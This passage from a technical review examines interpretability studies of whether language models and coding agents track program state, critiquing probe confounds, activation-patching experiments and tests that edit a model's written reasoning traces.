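Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents maintain a representation of the program they are editing. They point out that probes trained on shuffled labels score about 0.50, but those probes would get that score whatever the real probes were detecting. They also kept all runs of a task together when dividing the data, which was a more useful precaution because it prevented the probes from memorising which tasks the agents solve.

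A probe could score well on these labels by detecting only whether the agent has edited the program yet. Before the first edit, each token has the label of the original program. That program fails the tests, because the task is to fix it, and it can't have fewer failing tests than itself or have broken a test that it passes. Three of the four labels are therefore always 0 until the agent makes an edit. Suppose half of the hidden states come from before the first edit, and the program passes its tests in half of the rest. A probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit would then predict whether the program passes with an AUC of 0.83. The real proportions may be different, but a comparison with this simple cue would be much more informative than one with shuffled labels.

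The agent's text contains other cues. The agent runs tests and reads the results, so a hidden state may reflect a message that the tests passed. Task difficulty is another cue, since edits succeed more often on easy tasks, and a probe can learn general signs of an easy task and recognize them in tasks it hasn't seen.

The parsing probes may be relying on the programming language as a cue. SWE-bench Pro uses several languages, and only 52% to 57% of its labels were positive, compared with more than 92% in SWE-bench Verified. On Pro, a probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored within 0.02 of the best layer's probe for both models. When Silva and colleagues trained parsing probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, the scores fell to around chance.

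The probes for passing the tests transferred much better, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.78 at the best layers. Cues peculiar to one benchmark can't explain this transfer, but cues that both benchmarks share could, such as whether the agent has made an edit or seen a test pass.

### Predicting edits 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the same properties up to 50 steps ahead. For Laguna on Verified, the AUC for predicting whether the tests would pass fell from about 0.77 at the current step to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead and about 0.52 at 50. On Pro, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then to about 0.60. They call how far ahead the probes can predict the agent's "latent programming horizon" and estimate it at roughly 25 steps.

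Since the median run has only two edits, the program and its label are often the same ten steps later. A probe that detects the current label will therefore predict many later labels without predicting any edits. Jin and Rinard allowed for this with a no-change baseline, which beat all their probes at predicting one step ahead. Silva and colleagues compare their curves only with chance. Task difficulty could explain much of the probes' remaining success, because a task that is easy now will still be easy in 50 steps.

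The choice of examples may have made the simple cues more useful. To look 50 steps ahead, the researchers had to leave out the last 50 steps of every run. Because no run could exceed 100 steps, all the examples come from the first 50, when many agents haven't edited anything yet. This could explain why the AUC at the current step is higher here than the 0.73 in the main test.

With ten runs per task, the researchers could do a much stricter test. They could compare hidden states from different runs of the same task, after the same number of edits and the same test results, to see whether the probe still distinguishes edits that work from edits that don't. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will produce the right answer. States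 from early in the reasoning do so more often, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only information a probe can use. The real probes score 0.26 to 0.28 higher than the control probes on average.

### Success predicted before any code exists

Probes can predict whether a model's code will be correct before the model has written any. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The model solved 40.1% of the problems on its first attempt, and a linear probe on these hidden states predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.88.

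Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66. Di Cicco removed its influence by fitting a straight line between prompt length and each number in the hidden state, then subtracting the fitted values. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.84 on what remained.

Length is only a rough sign of difficulty, though. LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard, and Di Cicco didn't control for these levels. Suppose the levels were equally common and the model solved 85% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. A probe that detected only the level would have an AUC of 0.87.

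Such probes may not detect quite the same difficulty levels that people assign. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted success on mathematics and programming problems from hidden states before the model answered. They found a kind of difficulty that was specific to each model and differed from human judgements. This could be useful for sending hard problems to a stronger model, but it only reflects how well a problem suits a model and gives no information about the steps of any program.

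Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of a correctness score comes from the problem alone. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs per LiveCodeBench problem. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, the end of the finished program, and the end of a later prompt that showed the program and asked if it was correct. They calculated AUC over all programs, and again comparing only programs written for the same problem.

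| Where the probe read the hidden state | Qwen3-Coder: all programs | Qwen3-Coder: same problem | gpt-oss: all programs | gpt-oss: same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| End of the finished program | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| When asked if it is correct | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe access to the program barely changed the overall score. A probe with access to only the prompt can't distinguish between ten programs written from that prompt, so its scores in the "same problem" columns must be near 0.5. The other probes did only a little better for this model. Qwen3-Coder's 0.90 therefore mostly measures which problems the model can solve.

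The scores of 0.78 and 0.77 for gpt-oss can't come from the difficulty of the problem, which was the same for every program compared. The probes must have used something in the code, but it could be length or style as much as behaviour. When Campos and colleagues trained the probes on one programming language and tested them on another, both scores fell to about 0.6. The drop should have been smaller if the probes had found a general sign of correct behaviour.

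### What a correctness probe picks up

Researchers can also remove the effect of difficulty by training on pairs of programs for the same task. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026). Their simplest probe subtracts the average hidden state of the incorrect programs from that of the correct ones to get a direction, then scores a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

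With the best settings, this method picked the correct program out of four 71% to 77% of the time on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. But in the training pairs, the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one was a model's failed attempt. They could differ in style, variable names and approach, so the direction may partly reflect who wrote the code.

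Ribeiro and colleagues expected a clearer signal from pairs that differed only in the fault. They made small changes to correct solutions, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the versions that failed the tests. A probe trained on these pairs chose the correct program in 83.3% of new BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind. But when choosing among four programs, it picked the correct one only 19.6% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for probes trained on the original pairs. On HumanEval, accuracy fell much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

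This may be because small automatic changes often leave code that looks odd, such as `if True:` or a function that unexpectedly returns `None`. A probe could detect this without any information about what the program does. Such a probe would not help judge a failed attempt that reads naturally. Ribeiro and colleagues also had a model rewrite the faulty programs while preserving their behaviour, and the scores hardly changed, so simple differences in naming or layout are probably not the cause.

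Probes that must locate a fault come closer to measuring the program's behaviour. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) predicted whether whole programs were correct with an AUC of up to 0.90, but found it much harder to pick out faulty lines from a mixture of correct and incorrect programs. When the program was known to be wrong, the three highest-ranked lines included the point of failure 81% of the time in the best setting. Knowing which lines are likely to go wrong is still different from knowing what they do, since programmers often suspect a complicated line before they understand it.

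A representation of program state has to differ even between runs that are equally easy for the model. `f` executes the same lines for `[3, 4, 6]` and `[7, 2, 2]`, so a model should find both inputs about equally hard, but after step 7 `total` is 4 in one run and 2 in the other. A probe couldn't recover those values from a signal that only indicates whether the model's answer will probably be right. Of the probes described here, only Jin and Rinard's had to predict states of this kind, and their programs had no variables, conditions or loops.

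*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that even when a probe reads program state correctly, the model's later layers may be unable to decode that information. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

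## Testing whether a model uses the program state it holds

To test whether a model uses a value, researchers change the hidden state that holds it and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Swapping a value between twin programs

The usual method uses a hidden state from another run of the same model. Suppose a model reads three assignments and must then give the value of `c`.

```
1  a = 4
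2  b = a
3  c = b
```

The correct answer is 4. A twin program is identical except that it starts with `a = 7`, so its answer is 7. The researcher runs the model on the twin and saves the hidden state of one token after one layer, such as the `a` at the end of line 2 after layer 6. The researcher then runs the model on the original program up to the same layer, replaces the same token's hidden state with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

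If the model now answers 7, that hidden state carried the value and the answer depended on it. An answer of 4 is harder to interpret, because the model may keep the value at a different token, may have copied it elsewhere in an earlier layer, or may hold it in that hidden state without using it.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, set out the usual measure of success, interchange intervention accuracy:

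IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[M(b ← s) = H(b ← s)].

Here M(b ← s) is the model's answer to program b after researchers swap in part of a hidden state from program s. H(b ← s) is the answer that a simple step-by-step account of the task gives after the same swap, and 1[…] is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. For the three assignments, the account is "look up each variable in turn". The measure suits any task for which researchers can write such an account. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), for example, applies it to a language model that tracks what the characters in a story believe.

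Some swaps succeed however the model computes its answer. Replacing the 4 on line 1 before the first layer amounts to giving the model the twin program, and replacing the last token's hidden state after the last layer copies in a finished answer. Only swaps between these extremes provide evidence about how the model works.

In a chain of plain assignments, the value of `a` is also the final answer, so a successful swap could have moved either a stored variable or an early guess at the answer. Programs with arithmetic make it possible to tell which. Suppose two programs end with `c = a + b`, where `a` and `b` are 4 and 2 in the first and 7 and 1 in the second, so the answers are 6 and 8. Moving only the value of `a` from the second program into the first should give 7 + 2 = 9, which is neither program's original answer.

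A hidden state also holds much more than one value, so replacing all of it is a crude test. Muratore and Mathis, like many others, replace only the part that lies along a few chosen directions:

h_new = πh_s + (I − π)h_b,

where π picks out those directions, h_s comes from the source program and h_b from the program under test. Even then, as they point out, a swap can sometimes change the output through a route unrelated to the variable that the researcher had in mind.

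### A small model that learns to follow assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 37.8-million-parameter model only on chains of variable assignments. Each program has 16 assignments, such as `b = 8` or `q = b`, and a 17th line that names the variable to look up. Finding its value takes one to four steps back through the program, which also contains other chains as distractions.

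The model's accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps it scored about 12%, roughly the same as picking a digit at random. It then reached 56% by answering with the number on line 1 or, less often, line 2, which is correct fairly often because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, it learned to follow the assignments and scored over 99.9% on new programs. Five more training runs from different random starting points showed the same pattern.

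To see how the finished model finds a value, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, saved the new hidden states, and swapped them into the original run one place at a time. When the answer was not on the first two lines, the value moved down the chain. In the three-line example, the `a` on line 2 would pick up the 4 in about layer 6 or 7, the `b` on line 3 would do so slightly later, and the last layers would send it to the point where the model answers.

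Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, carry out the steps of a chain. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses one rule instead of learning a separate one for each step. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions that encode numbers and 26 that encode variable names. Swapping only those parts of the hidden state changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names.

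The model kept using the early shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, it usually sent that number straight to the answer position in its first layers, without following the chain. This didn't affect the test score, because every test program was the same length as the training programs. But when the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, whereas when the answer was further down, the model stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines and on chains of up to 13 steps.

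The model therefore scored 99.9% using two methods, only one of which works on programs of other lengths. A tester who happened to try shorter programs would have found the failures without looking inside the model, but the interventions explain why they occur only when the answer is on line 1.

Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables from this model's hidden state at the end of each line, and the probes did surprisingly badly. The best probe got the complete program state right 8.9% of the time, and individual values that the program had assigned right 30.9% of the time. The probes missed information that the model was using, whereas the usual worry is that probes find information the model ignores.

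Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the assignments needed to answer the question. That can't be the full explanation, because the question comes last and information in this model flows only forwards, so the hidden states on the assignment lines must be the same whichever variable the question names. More likely, the hidden states on each line hold the value of the variable assigned there, and the model never gathers the values in one place.

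These programs never change a variable once they have set it, and they do no arithmetic. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a task closer to a loop, in which each step multiplies the current value s by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. They trained a three-layer model to work through the steps in a series of hidden vectors instead of in writing. In two-step problems, they replaced the vectors with those from a problem with a different intermediate value but the same last input. This changed the model's answer, mainly when they replaced the earliest vectors. The intermediate value is not itself the answer, so the model had to be combining it with the last input.

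On problems with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values. The task makes some of the earlier values unnecessary. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, so most of what happened before that step no longer matters. When they divided by a prime number instead, which removes this simplification, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

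### When an answer is readable and when it is usable

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 16 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. They generated 24,300 short Python programs in six equal groups covering passing values along, arithmetic, branches, function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Every answer is a single digit, which the model gives immediately after a comment such as `# The value of result is "`.

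Chen and colleagues read the hidden state of the prompt's last token after every layer, using both a linear probe trained separately for each layer and the model's own later layers. For the second method, they save the hidden state, give the model a new prompt that contains only the closing comment and no code, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers produce a digit. They also subtract the model's bias toward particular digits given the comment alone, since it tends to continue that comment with a 1. If the digit is correct, the saved hidden state already held everything the later layers needed.

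In Chen and colleagues' main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first found the answer an average of 10.7 layers before both methods found it at the same layer. This gap is about 38% of the model's depth, and it ranged from 24% to 42% in the other models. Chen and colleagues conclude that an answer is often present in the hidden state well before the model can use it.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the method. The researchers train a new probe for every layer, but the model's later layers were never trained to read a hidden state separated from its program. A single correct layer is also enough to set the probe's starting point. A probe that always guessed the most common digit would count as correct from the first layer on every program with that answer, and some digits are much more common than others in these programs. Chen and colleagues also tried requiring several correct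 layers in a row, which left the gap at about 10 layers, but this wouldn't rule out a probe that makes the same guess at every layer.

Removing the code may also make a hidden state seem less usable than it is, because in a normal run the later layers can still attend to the program. On programs where the two methods never agreed on the correct digit, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 17.7% of answers right, above the 10% expected from random digits. It may have reached some of these answers by attending to the code again in its last layers.

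Chen and colleagues use the two readings to find where the model fails. The correct answer may never become usable, or it may become usable at some layer and then be overtaken by a wrong digit in a later one. The table shows how harder programs affected their main model. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Programs | Answer usable at some layer | Usable, and final answer right | Share of usable answers kept |
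|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, one deep | 79% | 61.1% | 77% |
| Function calls, three deep | 40% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Arithmetic, two steps | 68.0% | 42.6% | 63% |
| Arithmetic, four steps | 60.1% | 12.6% | 21% |

For arithmetic, they conclude that the model usually reaches a usable answer and then fails to keep it, and the figures support this. For function calls, they conclude that the main problem is reaching a usable answer at all. The figures don't support this, because most of the loss came after the answer had supposedly become usable. Going from one call to three halved the share of programs with a usable answer, but it cut the share of those answers that the model kept from 77% to 6%.

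Some of these "usable" answers may be coincidences. There are only ten digits and the model has 28 layers, so an answer that changes from one wrong digit to another across layers will sometimes be right by chance. When Chen and colleagues required both readings to be correct for three layers in a row, about a quarter of the usable answers no longer qualified.

Interventions give some evidence that a usable answer can get lost. For programs where this seemed to happen, the researchers took the hidden state from the layer where the answer first became usable and blended it into a later layer with a weight of 30%. At the nearest later layer they tried, this corrected 47.8% of the wrong answers, averaged over the six groups. The same procedure left 60% to 96% of right answers intact, depending on the group. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which layer to copy, so they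 were reinserting a hidden state already known to produce that digit. Blending in an equally strong hidden state from an unrelated program would be a better control.

### Why an unrolled loop can be harder

Chen and colleagues studied loop unrolling because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had reported drops in accuracy when loops were unrolled. Chen and colleagues' matched programs avoid the counting problem that probably inflated those drops, and the difference is modest. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got about 42% of the loops and 35% of the unrolled versions right, excluding the 1.6% of programs where the probe never found the answer.

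The probe found the answer at similar depths in the loop and unrolled versions, but the answer became usable less often in the unrolled ones. The gap was largest for programs that repeat `a, b = b, a + 1` two, three or four times and return `a`. Chen and colleagues compared 107 matched pairs of these programs. The model's runs on the two versions were similar up to layer 21. After that, the model gave the correct digit a higher logit in the loop version, and the difference grew in later layers. A logit is the score a model assigns to a token before converting scores to probabilities.

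They traced the difference mainly to the feed-forward part of the late layers, which processes each token separately, rather than to attention. To test this, they took 70 pairs where the model got the unrolled version wrong and transplanted the output of these components from the loop run into the unrolled run. The table shows how much of the gap in the correct digit's logit each transplant closed.

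| Transplant into the unrolled run | Logit gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output of layers 25 and 26, from the matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output of layer 26, from the matching loop | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output of layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |
| Attention output of layer 26, from the matching loop | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |

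The most successful transplant closed most of the gap but left 57 of the 70 answers wrong. It raised the correct digit's logit by 0.87 on average, which isn't enough if a wrong digit leads by more. The model may also have got the loop version wrong in some of these pairs, in which case even closing the gap completely wouldn't correct the answer.

Transplanting layer 26 from the matching program closed 59.8% of the gap, but transplanting it from an unrelated program closed 29.5%, so about half of the effect was not specific to the matching program. At that layer, the matching transplant corrected one answer and the unrelated transplant corrected none. The 13 corrections came from transplanting two layers, which was not tested with the unrelated program. The matching loop also has the same answer as the unrolled program, and layers 25 and 26 are very close to the output, so the transplant may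 simply push the model towards that digit. A donor with the same answer but a different calculation would show whether anything else about the loop matters.

The experiment shows where the loop version gains its advantage, but not why. The loop may make a shortcut easier. After an even number n of repetitions, `a` has grown by n / 2, and after an odd number the answer is the starting value of `b` plus (n − 1) / 2. The loop version gives n as a number in the function call, while the unrolled version requires a model to count identical lines, which models often do badly. If this is right, the model does better on loops because it can avoid tracking the state. Adding one line to both versions that breaks the pattern would test this, because the formula would no longer work.

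The finding about feed-forward layers may not extend to other models. In a separate analysis of cases where wrong digits overtook right ones in late layers, the main cause was attention in the Qwen2.5 base models and the feed-forward layers in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

### Right values behind wrong answers

When a probe finds the correct value on a question the model gets wrong, the model may have held the answer and failed to give it. Two studies from September 2026 examine this idea. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gave models eight names, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the names. The task is like eight assignments and a lookup, with new pairs each time so that the model can't have memorised them.

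The researchers tested 16 open models and examined the wrong answers of the 14 that made enough mistakes. On average, a linear probe identified the correct word in about 32% of these cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different name, the probe's output usually changed to match. The probe was therefore detecting which word belonged to the name in question, not just which words were in the prompt.

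They then tried to correct the errors without using the right answers. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector to the hidden state:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖,

where μ_probe is the average hidden state for questions whose answer is the probe's choice, μ_model is the average for the model's choice, and α sets the strength. In a version of the task with six pairs, this raised the accuracy of all eight models they tried, by 16.8 points on average. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, went from 32% to 75%. Random vectors of the same length corrected only 2% to 18% of errors, depending on the model, so the direction mattered.

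This is good evidence that the later layers can act on such a signal. It doesn't establish that they normally do, because the researchers made the signal much stronger than it was. The task also leaves out reassignment, which programs do constantly and which makes a variable's current value much more useful to know than its first. When a later instruction replaced one of the words, as reassignment replaces a variable's value, the probe's accuracy on wrong answers fell to near the level of guessing. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt didn't help the model.

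Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed this up with Python programs in which models had to track a variable's value. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would, across all six models tested. But the recovered value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did not beat the model's own output scores for any of the six.

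They give an example that shows why a probe finding the right value when the model answers wrongly doesn't prove much. To apply it to the function `f`, suppose the right answer is either 3 or 4. The model always gives 3 a score of 0, and it gives 4 a score of −1 when 4 is right and −2 when 4 is wrong. It always answers 3, because 0 is the higher score. Whenever the model is wrong, a good probe can read the right answer, 4, from its hidden state. But the output scores contain the same information, since 4 scores −1 only when it is right. The model errs because it scores 4 too low, not because information is lost between the hidden state and the output.

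Information theory puts this more generally. Let Z be the correct value, R the last hidden state and S the output scores. The model computes S from R, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S),

where H measures how much uncertainty about Z remains. The hidden state can't tell us less than the scores do. To show that it tells us more, a researcher has to train one decoder on hidden states and another on the complete set of scores, then compare them on the same questions. Comparing a probe with the model's top answer isn't enough, because the top answer throws away most of what the scores contain.

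Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this comparison with Pythia-1.4B on a task with names and words. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoder for hidden states was right 14.0% of the time and the decoder for scores was right 18.1% of the time. The two were almost equal on a more sensitive measure that accounts for confidence. The decoders had only about 20 training examples for each possible answer, so the study may have missed a real advantage for the hidden states.

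"Hidden knowledge" is therefore too strong a term for these errors. Someone who hesitates between 3 and 4 and writes down 3 isn't concealing the right answer. Much of what the probes found could be such hesitation, which a tester can often detect without a probe by looking at the model's second choice or asking the question several times. But a model whose second choice is right has probably got further towards the answer than one that answers at random, and marking only the top answer hides that difference.

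Results on more realistic code were much weaker. For functions from MBPP and HumanEval, a probe recovered a variable's final value on wrong answers about as often as guessing among the values present would. On CRUXEval, probes at the answer position recovered the input, which is written in the prompt, 13 to 16 times as often as chance, but the output, which the model has to compute, only 3 to 5 times as often. The models got only 7 to 12 CRUXEval questions wrong, far fewer than the minimum of 40 that Ravulapalli and Chadha had set, so the test provides little evidence about errors. Still, the difference between inputs and outputs suggests that probes on real programs may mostly recover values written in the prompt.

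### Following a misleading comment through larger models

All these experiments involve short programs, very short answers and models that answer directly. They also need access to hidden states, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used interchange interventions on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The same group had earlier compared a model's prediction error on confusing code with programmers' brain responses. For this study, they wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In the first, the names and comments match the code. In the second, a name or comment is misleading, such as "odd" in a function that tests for even numbers. In the third, the names and comments stay the same but the code changes, for instance from `== 0` to `== 1`.

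The conflicts lowered accuracy on output prediction by an average of 40 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading text implied. The drop is large partly because the researchers kept only functions whose altered versions caused trouble for at least one of the models. Their interventions are more informative. The researchers swapped the hidden state of one token at a time between two versions and measured how far the model's preference moved from one answer towards the other, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way).

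Swapping the hidden state of the edited word in early layers had an effect of about 1, as did swapping that of the last token in late layers. Both results are almost inevitable, because the early swap nearly turns one prompt into the other and the late swap transfers an answer the model has already computed. The more informative result came from around layers 10 and 11, where the difference between the versions had reached a few other tokens. Swapping one of these had a typical effect of 0.52. In one function, changing "even" to "odd" affected the hidden state of the 0 in the code's test for even numbers, and the model's answer depended on that change.

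This may explain how a misleading comment causes errors. By the middle layers, the comment has already changed how the model represents the code, so the model doesn't seem to work out the program's result first and then choose between the code and the comment at the end. But Abdelsalam and colleagues counted a token as important only if swapping it moved the preference by at least 0.3, which makes 0.52 less impressive than it sounds. Half of the runs had at most one such token. Their method also tracks the difference between two prompts, so it can't show whether the model had represented the variables' values correctly before the comment interfered.

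### Editing a written trace

When a model writes out a trace before it answers, researchers can intervene on the program's state by changing a value in the text instead of editing the model's hidden states. They then check whether the answer changes to match. This method works on much larger models. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 12 open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters.

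For CRUXEval, each model wrote a trace of the variables and then the output. If the trace was right, the researchers changed one value to a wrong one and worked out what the function would return with that value. If the trace was wrong, they corrected it. They then gave the model the edited trace and asked for the output again.

| Model | Answer agrees with the model's own trace | Answer follows the edited trace |
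|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% |

The largest Qwen3 model was the most consistent with its own traces and the least likely to follow an edited trace. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models work out the answer directly from the code and input, which are still in the prompt. A model's answer can therefore agree with its trace even if the model didn't use the trace to reach it.

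A model that ignores the false value may be correctly rejecting a mistake, since the question asks what the function returns, and altering the trace doesn't change that. A programmer who noticed that someone had altered a line of their notes would rightly go back to the code. But when Somov and colleagues told two 8-billion-parameter models that someone might have altered the trace and that it took priority over the code, the models followed the trace about as often as they did without the instruction. Rejecting a mistake therefore can't be the main explanation for those models. They didn't test the instruction on the 235-billion-parameter model, where this explanation is most plausible.

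The models also followed false values more often than corrections, which seems to count against the idea that they reject mistakes. But the researchers could only correct traces that the model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder functions, where the output is also harder to work out from a correct trace.

When the models had to pass the trace to a tool that computed the answer, the tool's result nearly always matched the edited trace. This mainly shows that the models can copy a trace into a tool call, since the tool computes the answer, though Somov and colleagues take it as confirmation that the models had been bypassing the trace.

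Despite these results, written state can still be useful to a model. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except the intermediate results from a model's written reasoning did not lower its performance, so the values seem to matter more than the words around them. How much an answer depends on the written state also varies with what else the model can see. In the CRUXEval experiment, the model can always recover a lost value by starting again from the input, but in the dynamic scratchpad of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues it can't, because it sees only the code and the current state.

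Somov and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. Researchers could test those models with an edit that doesn't contradict the program. For example, a debugger lets a programmer pause a run, set `total` to 20 and continue. A model given the same instruction should continue from 20, and an answer based on the original value would be wrong.
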